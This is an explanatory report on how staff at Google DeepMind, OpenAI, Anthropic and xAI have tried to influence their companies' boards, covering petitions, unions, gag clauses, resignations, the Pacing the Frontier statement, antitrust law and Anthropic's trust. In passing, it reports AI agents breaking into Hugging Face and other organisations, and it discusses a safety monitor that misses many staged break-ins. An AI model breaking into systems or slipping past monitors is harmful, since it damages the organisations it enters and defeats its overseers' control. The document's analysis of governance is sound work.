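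The board seems to have done very little. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a DeepMind safety council, probably the same body, that included Musk. The council met once, at SpaceX, and Musk concluded it was worthless. He helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor, in December 2015.

### Why did the talks on independence fail?

The founders then asked for a different legal structure, like those that nonprofit groups use, because they feared that a single company would control the powerful AI they were researching. Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had been negotiating with Google for years, and Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) summarises her report.

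British nonprofits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members but no shares, so nobody can buy control of them. If DeepMind had become one, Google could still have paid for its research and used the results under a contract, but it could have replaced directors who refused a request only if the company's rules gave it that right. According to Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the founders called their plan a "global interest company".

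DeepMind was in a poor position to bargain. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet forgave it a debt of £1.1 billion. A new backer would have had to replace Google's money and computing power, and Google could have kept the technology DeepMind had already developed.

Google ended the talks in April 2021. It has not published its reasons, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI the key to the company's future and was unlikely to give control of it to directors he couldn't remove. Olson reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. An employee who objected to an executive's decision would therefore have been appealing to that executive's colleagues.

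For *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a later history of DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby spoke to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Because the book draws so heavily on one founder, it is better evidence of what the founders wanted than of why Google refused.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The combined laboratory builds Gemini, Google's main AI model, so separating it from Google would now be much harder than it would have been in 2021.

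### Project Maven and the pledge of 2018

Google's staff had more success than DeepMind's founders, at least for a while. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google was one of its contractors. In April 2018, employees wrote to Pichai asking him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. More than 4,000 of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees eventually signed:

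4,000 ÷ 85,000 = 4.7%

About a dozen people resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

The employees got most of what they had asked for, but granting it cost Google little. Executives had told them that the contract was worth about $9 million, although some at Google hoped it would lead to far more business. The employees changed what Google did but did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other suppliers. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that the military has used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war.

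Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis, who had obtained the ban on military use in 2014, co-wrote the post that announced the new principles and mentioned global competition for leadership in AI. The principles now call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Google's executives had written the original pledge and could withdraw it without asking anyone.

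### The ethics council that lasted nine days

In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions about AI. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. About 2,500 employees, or 2.4 percent of Alphabet's staff, signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the whole council nine days after announcing it.

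The petitioners had only wanted James to go, but Google dissolved the whole council. This removed an outside body that might have listened to employees' objections, though it could only have given advice. Seven years later, DeepMind staff were again asking Google to create an independent body to oversee ethics.

### The 2024 letter and the Pentagon deal

By 2024, staff at DeepMind were worried that Google was breaking the promise it had made when it bought the laboratory. Time magazine reported that August that about 200 of them, or 5 percent, had signed a letter dated 16 May. The signers cited reports that Google was selling cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate, cut off any military users, and set up a body to prevent military use in future.

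Google answered that Project Nimbus, its contract with the Israeli government, was not aimed at classified or weapons-related work. The signatories told Time that they had received no meaningful response. A DeepMind employee said in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) that leaders had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures and given "non-answers" at staff meetings.

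About the same share of DeepMind's employees signed the letter as Alphabet's had signed the Maven petition, but Google had much more to lose with Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shared with Amazon. Google had also become more willing to punish protesters, and in 2024 it fired 28 employees who had taken part in protests against Nimbus.

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, according to Fortune (2026). That is only about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's workforce, though the share at DeepMind may have been much higher. According to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, the reported terms let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight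 and control". Under those terms, Google cannot veto how the Pentagon decides to use the models.

Refusing military work had also become riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others signed similar deals. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the order in court. When Google gave way to its staff in 2018, it risked little more than one small contract.

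Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* quotes a post in which he wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the Pentagon contract. If his account is right, employees who trusted those managers had little reason to organise until it was too late.

### Can a union bargain over what DeepMind builds?

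After years of petitions, some of DeepMind's London staff decided to unionise. In May 2026, they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

The CWU announced that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had backed the request. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Both statements can be true because only union members voted, and they may have been a small part of the roughly 1,000 staff the unions wanted to represent.

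Google turned down the request on 20 May but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, Reuters reported. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) called the talks a historic first. If such talks fail, British unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition.

By 1 December, the London staff were about to vote. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says the vote covers 1,200 staff and the union needs only more votes for than against. The organisers hope that over half of the office will take part. If 601 people voted and 301 said yes, the union would win recognition with the support of about a quarter of the staff, which would be too few for a convincing strike.

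Winning the vote may not give the staff any say over military contracts. According to Steinhorn, whose account relies on supporters of the union, DeepMind argues that they could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. In May, a spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). These are close to the subjects on which British law guarantees a union bargaining rights when an employer is forced to recognise it.

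Google could agree to discuss much more. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, says collective agreements can also cover the "allocation of work or duties". A right to refuse military projects fits that description fairly well, but a demand that Google end a Pentagon contract does not, because it concerns Google's customers rather than its employees' duties.

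Even a generous agreement might not be binding. British law presumes that a collective agreement is unenforceable in court unless it is in writing and expressly says otherwise, and few do. If Google broke the agreement, the staff's main remedy would be to strike.

Some DeepMind employees have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. British law protects strikers only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as their pay, conditions or duties, and the union has balloted them properly. A strike over assignment to military work would probably be easier to defend legally than one against the war in Gaza. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years, so a strike could hurt the company. But Google also employs AI researchers outside Britain who could keep working on Gemini, and Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind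 staff vote to unionize* (2026) suggests a union might lead Google to slow its British investment.

Google has been more accommodating towards another union. In November, it agreed to let Prospect recruit in its British offices (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement covers about 7,000 employees but excludes DeepMind's, and a separate arrangement is expected for them (UA.News, *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*). Google said it signed to comply with a new employment law, so the deal is weak evidence that it has become more favourable to unions.

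| Campaign | Main demand | Participants | Result | Position after Google revised its principles in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and never build technology for war | More than 4,000, about 5% of Alphabet | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI weapons | Google dropped the pledge |
| Ethics council, 2019 | Remove one member | About 2,500, or 2.4% of Alphabet | Google dissolved the council | Staff were still asking for an independent ethics body in 2026 |
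| DeepMind letter, 2024 | End military use of DeepMind's technology | About 200, or 5% of DeepMind | None of the demands met | Google agreed to classified military work in 2026 |
| Pentagon letter, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | More than 600, about 0.3% of Alphabet | Google signed the deal | Began after the revision |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | Union recognition, an end to military use and a right to refuse work | 98% of CWU members at DeepMind | Voluntary recognition refused; staff vote still to come on 1 December | Began after the revision |

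### A lifetime ban on criticism

DeepMind's staff won a quicker concession in autumn 2026, one that required Google to give up almost nothing. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over military work and told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just resigned, published the clause. He said he had complained about it in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September, and that nothing had changed.

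Colleagues checked their own contracts and found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, and some posted a "1984" emoji. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Days later, Google said it had removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts.

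Existing contracts still contained the clause. British law already voids such a clause where it would stop a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but an engineer may not want to risk her savings on a court agreeing that her disclosure qualifies. One employee told The Washington Post that an unenforceable ban could serve only to "intimidate people", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. By December, Google was considering changing the old contracts too, according to Steinhorn.

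As with OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, publicity produced a concession within days.

### Why shareholder proposals fail at Alphabet

Under American rules, Alphabet employees who disagree with executives can submit a proposal to the annual meeting only if they own voting stock. Google pays its staff in Class C shares, which carry no votes, so an employee would have to buy Class A shares and usually hold at least $2,000 of them for three years, or larger amounts for less time.

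Her proposal would then almost certainly lose if Larry Page and Sergey Brin opposed it. Suppose they hold 51 percent of the votes and she persuades holders of two thirds of the rest:

0.49 × 2/3 = 32.7%

In June 2024, shareholders rejected a proposal from the investment firm Trillium Asset Management to make AI oversight an explicit duty of the board's audit committee. Passing it would not have stopped any particular release. Most such proposals are advisory, so directors can ignore them even if they pass.

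A large vote can still embarrass a board. If 33 percent of votes are in favour, an investor who knows how the founders voted can work out that most other shareholders disagreed with them. But the vote cannot take away Page and Brin's majority at the next meeting, so the directors have much less to fear than they would at a company with one vote per share.

### Objecting at xAI

xAI's safety staff have even fewer people to appeal to, because Elon Musk both runs the company and controls its parent, SpaceX.

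In January 2026, xAI faced an international scandal because users were making sexualised images of real women and of children with its chatbot, Grok. CNN reported that Musk had earlier complained in a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. None of the three publicly said they had resigned over safety, so the timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. The following month, The Verge quoted former employees who said that xAI effectively no longer had a safety function and that Musk equated safety with censorship. They spoke anonymously and had left a company in turmoil, but their account is consistent with CNN's.

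The objection was therefore mainly about harmful content and missing safeguards, not about a model escaping human control, and this affected which legal routes were open. California's SB 53 had just come into force, but sexualised images do not meet its definition of a catastrophic risk. An employee in California would have done better to report to the attorney general and rely on the state's general whistleblower law, because sexual images of children are illegal.

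Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation that January, and xAI restricted the image tool around the same time. Regulators in several countries were already threatening action. No internal appeal is known to have achieved as much, and probably no one at the company could have granted one against Musk's wishes.

### From military contracts to weak monitors

Most of the campaigns at Google have been about who uses its models, not whether the models work safely. In an interview described in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Liguori said the danger came from "a specific human choice" and that talk of rogue AI lets leaders avoid responsibility. A perfectly reliable model would not satisfy her, since it might make a war she opposes easier to fight. The engineer with the faulty monitor, by contrast, might have no objection to any of Google's customers once somebody fixed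 the monitor.

Kirsch's objection combines the two. According to Mint, he said that current models were "not robust enough" for military use and that Google seemed to have little ability to monitor how its systems are used after delivery. Classified networks are often cut off from the internet, so even if our engineer's monitor caught every break-in on one, the alert might never reach anyone at Google. She could therefore oppose the Pentagon deployment on purely technical grounds.

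Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles, gives staff dedicated channels for concerns and prohibits retaliation. An engineer should probably expect those channels to work better for a faulty monitor than they did for the military campaigns, because managers also don't want Gemini breaking into customers' computers, and they can repair the monitor without giving up a line of business. If the repair would delay an important launch, though, it could cost Google far more than Maven did. She would also struggle to attract 4,000 signatures, because anyone can form a view on military AI by reading the news, but few of her colleagues could judge her test results. She may not be allowed to show those results to outsiders.

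The right to refuse work, which the union wants, would help Liguori much more than it would help our engineer. Someone who refuses to build a targeting system at least keeps her own labour out of it. If our engineer refused to work on the monitor, Google could launch on time with a worse one. She would need the right to block the launch by withholding her signature, or an independent body with the power to delay it.

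## What do employees gain by organising across companies?

If our engineer persuades her whole team to demand a delay, her company can still replace anyone who refuses to work, perhaps with staff from a rival. Its directors can also argue that a delay would only let a less careful company launch first. Both are good responses, but they depend on what happens at other companies, so some employees have tried to organise with people who work there.

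Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If the comparison is right, a letter from employees can achieve very little. The table shows why, using invented scores for how one company's directors might value each outcome.

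| What the company does | Score if its rival delays | Score if its rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | 8 | 2 |
| Launches, with directors who care only about winning | 12 | 5 |
| Launches, with directors who also fear an unsafe race | 7 | 5 |

Directors who care only about winning should launch whether the rival delays (12 against 8) or launches (5 against 2). Nothing they learn about the rival's intentions will change their minds, so only an enforceable agreement would help.

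Directors who fear an unsafe race would rather delay if the rival does, by 8 to 7. They launch only because they don't trust the rival to wait. If *p* is the probability that it will wait, they should delay when

8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 75 percent. If a letter signed by the rival's chief scientist raises their estimate from 50 to 80 percent, they should delay, although the letter binds nobody. The difficulty is that a company that meant to race would also like its rivals to slow down, and would make the same promises.

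### The right to warn

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024) was an early attempt to organise across companies. Its 13 signatories, six of them anonymous according to The Hill, complained about confidentiality agreements and wanted to be free to speak. They asked AI companies for four promises but did not ask anyone to slow down.

| What the signatories asked for | What companies have adopted since | What is still missing |
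|---|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no threat to vested equity | OpenAI dropped its ban in May 2024; Google took its lifetime ban out of new contracts in 2026 | Google's older contracts still contained the ban that autumn |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous reporting lines, and California requires one at every large developer | No known anonymous line to an independent body |
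| A culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Many staff criticise their employers in public, and OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted outside assessors | Clear published rules on what staff may tell outsiders |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | No known promise from any leading company | All of it, though EU law protects some public disclosures |

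The letter probably did little to bring about the changes in the first two rows. OpenAI had dropped its ban and opened its anonymous line before the letter appeared, and California's legislature wrote the strongest rules on reporting channels. The last promise is the hardest for a company to make, because it would let an employee decide for herself that the other channels had failed and then publish the company's secrets.

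The letter's signatories revealed little, which critics could hold against them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage: some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Confidentiality agreements, which the signatories were protesting against, may have stopped them from saying more.

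None of the four promises would have put a company behind its rivals, so the signatories didn't need all the companies to act together. Staff who objected to military work in February 2026 did need them to. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept unrestricted use of its models, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter accusing officials of playing the companies off against each other. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also urged their employers to refuse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

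OpenAI, Microsoft and Google signed Pentagon deals even though employees had organised across companies. The employees had learned where their counterparts at rival companies stood, but the executives who would sign the contracts had made no commitments to one another.

### What did the signatories of Pacing the Frontier ask for?

On 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier (2026). This time many executives signed too, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

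The signatories asked the US government to back an international project that would create technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems might soon do much of the research that produces better AI systems, and that progress would then become too fast for people to understand or control. They thought society might need more time, but that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

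They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not say what the tools would be. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who suggested starting with more openness about how companies train their models and use them internally. Countries would then need a way to verify that others were keeping an agreement. In terms of the table of scores, verification would help even with directors who only want to win, if somebody also punished cheating.

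The signatories asked nothing of their own companies' boards. An engineer who wanted to delay a launch eight days away could therefore use the statement to show that her colleagues were worried, but not that her directors had refused a demand.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, thought the statement was too mild. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people with different fears sign. The Decoder reports that the signatories disagreed with one another. OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping.

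### Who signed?

The best breakdown by company comes from the first day's list, which akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of its 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had grown to 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. Later figures give a total of 1,386, including 394 from OpenAI. This is plausible given the earlier growth, but the first day's figures are easier to check because that whole list is public.

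Anthropic is the only one of the four for which these counts give a useful share of staff. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September:

533 ÷ 5,300 = 10.1%

The true share in July was probably a little higher, because the company was growing. Google's signatories were 0.1 percent of Alphabet's 190,000 employees, but most of those employees don't work on AI. The percentages circulating for OpenAI use headcounts from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs and may not update their profiles when they leave.

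About 24 percent of the first day's signatories were anonymous, compared with 46 percent for the right-to-warn letter. Signatories had less to fear in 2026 because their bosses were signing too. Some still left their companies. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI signed and was out of a job about two months later. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who also signed, resigned from Google DeepMind that autumn.

### What did the companies promise?

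OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement at once, but neither promised to slow down. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic said its research also pointed to a need for such tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

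Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, Axios reports, so the company could easily support it. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the initiative, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Because management helped write the petition, it is poor evidence that staff can make management act against its wishes.

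Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the statement a week later in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and called for mandatory rules on AI. But his argument relied heavily on the recent incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations.

The companies' most concrete steps came later. OpenAI paused some training in August, and in the autumn it and Anthropic agreed to let in outside assessors. The same worries may have influenced these steps, but the signatories had not asked for either. In a comment on his signature, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since started the AI company Thinking Machines, also asked companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have no known public agreement of that kind.

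### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training AI models for three years, signed Pacing the Frontier while at Anthropic. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that his posts attracted more than 150 million views.

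Coxon criticised Anthropic over the argument that a pause would only help its rivals. He thought his colleagues understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they trusted no other company to be as careful. Two senior researchers who were staying at Anthropic backed parts of what he said (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, speaking only for himself, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried.

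Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee. It also showed that an Anthropic researcher could criticise the company quite harshly in public and keep working there, at least for now. An employee with a narrower complaint about one product might not get the same treatment, because she could embarrass particular managers or reveal a secret.

The Irish Times reports that staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed Coxon's posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some urged their own executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. There is no report that anyone took these appeals to a board.

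Two days after the resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project. Its organisers wanted better safeguards and wanted staff to act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin wanted people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

This could address a weakness in the July statement, since staff could try to make a company keep its existing promises without waiting for a treaty. But no coalition membership figures, campaigns or agreements with companies have become public since September. The coalition's members may be keeping their work quiet to protect their jobs, or the project may have stalled.

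By the end of the week, executives were also calling for a slower pace. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, though he acknowledged some might not agree. On Saturday, Amodei wrote in a published essay, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined them.

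### Why did earlier resignations have less effect?

Two researchers had resigned publicly in February 2026 without any comparable response from executives. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned colleagues in a letter that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not explain what had made him leave, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He also made no demand for Anthropic to meet.

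Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, was more specific in a New York Times essay about the company's advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. But her argument was about one company's way of making money, so researchers elsewhere had less reason to take it up.

Coxon accused two companies of the same mistake, and colleagues publicly agreed with him. He also spoke after models had broken into real organisations, so readers no longer had to imagine a company losing control of its AI. Three resignations are too few to separate these explanations, but the timing probably mattered most. Sharma held a more senior safety job than Coxon, and his warning was at least as dramatic.

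### Did employees change the executives' minds?

A longer timeline makes it less likely that Coxon's resignation caused the calls for a slower pace, even though they followed within days.

| 2026 | Staff and security incidents | Company or executive |
|---|---|---|
| June | | Anthropic urges major AI companies to consider a coordinated pause |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 28–29 July | Staff publish Pacing the Frontier | Altman says companies may have to pace development, and that he has discussed this with the White House |
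| August | | OpenAI pauses some training, then begins training a model much more powerful than Astra on the 28th |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | |
| Later that week | Staff urge executives to pause | Altman tells staff OpenAI is willing to slow down with its rivals |
| 12 September | | Amodei publishes his essay |

Altman was talking about a slower pace six weeks before Coxon resigned, and he linked the idea to the models that had escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also recently written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Anthropic had raised the possibility of slowing down before the breach, so its position didn't come from the summer's incidents or the July statement.

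The security incidents probably did more than the employees to change OpenAI's behaviour. Its August pauses followed directly from the breach, and executives could see that a second breach might be much worse. Nolan describes the July letter and the growing concerns behind it, then writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training "partly in response". This is some evidence that staff mattered, but it doesn't show that the companies would have kept training without the letter.

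Nine people told The New York Times that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the Hugging Face breach to discuss what to do. So even where employees influenced executives, the breach had often persuaded those employees to act.

Staff more plausibly affected the timing and wording of the September statements. In July, OpenAI had described a slower pace as a future need, and Anthropic had talked about building tools. After a week of messages from worried employees, Altman was discussing a slowdown with the whole company, and Amodei was saying that the industry must slow down. Amodei may already have been writing his essay, but he had a good reason to publish it that week.

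The executives had promised much less than the employees who wanted a pause had asked for. A company that says it will slow down if its rivals do can keep going at full speed until they agree. The offer may have been an honest attempt to solve the problem of trust, but staff could not tell from the statement alone.

### Could the companies legally agree to slow down?

Competition law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and the companies might be able to charge more for their existing models.

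The agreement might break antitrust law even if the companies made it for safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court held that it couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that a temporary pause or a shared safety standard differs from a ban on price competition, but they would still be taking a large legal risk.

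OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be lawful, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. A law that ordered or clearly permitted a pause would largely resolve that legal question. Rivals are generally free to lobby the government together, so the request in *Pacing the Frontier* carried much less legal risk than a private pact would have.

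Competition law does not stop one company from delaying a model by itself, so an executive would be wrong to tell our engineer that it prevents him from repairing her monitor before the launch.

Employees have more freedom than their companies to act together, because American law exempts much ordinary union activity from competition law. But they can lose that protection by working with employers. In 1945, the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had worked with manufacturers and contractors to keep competitors out of the local market. A strike by staff over their own working conditions would therefore be legally safer than a plan agreed with executives at several companies to delay everyone's models.

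### Secrets, jobs and a union across companies

Suppose our engineer joins an encrypted chat with monitoring specialists from three rivals. She can tell them she is worried about the pace of development. But if she says that her monitor misses a third of staged break-ins, she has probably revealed confidential information, and neither California's SB 53 nor federal trade-secret immunity would protect her. Mentioning that the launch is in eight days could make things worse, because rivals who exchange launch dates may appear to be coordinating them.

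Her group is therefore likely to agree on general principles but lack the details that would make its warnings persuasive. Government agencies could help by confidentially collecting results from the same tests at every company. Staff could then campaign for a common standard without telling one another how far their companies were from meeting it.

Fear of dismissal is harder to measure, because a list of signatories leaves out people too frightened to sign. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn probably made employees more afraid of contacting outsiders privately than of signing a statement the company had endorsed.

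A union could offer protection that a petition can't. A commenter on *what if ai safety employees unionised*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests bargaining for strike pay, equity that keeps vesting during a strike, and a rule that companies may dismiss staff only for a good reason. The engineer whose 4,800 units vest over four years earns 100 a month, so without vesting protection, a three-month strike could leave her 300 units behind. The Google DeepMind staff who want a union in London have more experience of this kind of organising than most, but their proposed agreement would cover only one employer.

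Organising across companies would make it harder for a company to replace strikers with a rival's employees. It could also remove the advantage OpenAI's employees had in November 2023, when they could threaten to move to Microsoft. If staff at every company refused to work on a certain kind of model, none of them could get a job doing that work elsewhere. They would need savings or a strike fund, and the refusal would stop the work only if enough specialists joined.

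Employees may not have long to organise. The same commenter warns that researchers will lose their bargaining power once AI systems can do their research. A strike over an unsafe model would then threaten the company much less, since it could use its existing models to continue the work.

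## Do safety trusts or employee directors make a board more responsive to staff?

Petitions, resignations and unions put pressure on a board without changing who sits on it. Companies can change a board's membership in two main ways. They can let a body charged with protecting the company's mission choose some directors, as Anthropic does with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, or they can give employees seats, as German law requires of large companies. Either arrangement might give an engineer who wants a launch delayed a director who would listen, though neither was designed for that purpose.

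### How the trust chooses directors

When Anthropic closed its third large funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. The stock pays nothing, but it gives the five trustees the right to elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised more money.

The trust can now elect four of seven directors, but it has less control over the fourth seat. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust nominates this director but cannot appoint or remove anyone without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. HeadTopics compiled its article partly by machine from a Canadian news report, so it is not the best source, but The Standard reports from the filing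 itself that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. The trust can therefore count on only three of the seven directors, the same number that the founders can choose through the general vote.

Anthropic's trust has mostly picked experienced executives for the board. Its first choice, in 2024, was Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. In May 2025 it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reports that the trust cited his leadership experience, philanthropy and interest in AI's effects on society. It later chose Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic. None of the three made his career in AI safety. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

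These directors may still help our engineer. Narasimhan works in the drug industry, where companies must test a drug before they can sell it, so he may not need persuading that a failed test matters. But he would need someone, usually an executive, to explain why a monitor that misses a third of staged break-ins is dangerous.

Employees do not vote on who becomes a trustee. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", the company says, and no trustee may have a financial stake in the company. Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was one of the first five trustees. Later appointees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

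### Who can overrule the trust?

From the beginning, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust's terms, as lawyers who worked on its design explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

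A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was more reassuring. Its author obtained the charter and found that changing the main provisions on the trust required the approval of both a set proportion of stockholders and at least 75 percent of the board. On a full board of seven, that means six directors:

0.75 × 7 = 5.25

Two directors loyal to the trust could therefore have blocked a change. The author also read the charter as preventing Anthropic from disempowering the trust while Class T stock existed, but thought this reading "seems crazy" and might be mistaken.

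That was the charter before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the company's filing and finds that Anthropic added the founders' special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, after the first draft. The company also planned to give employees stock that would break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). This became the Class E stock, which is the basis for thezvi's conclusion that founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust.

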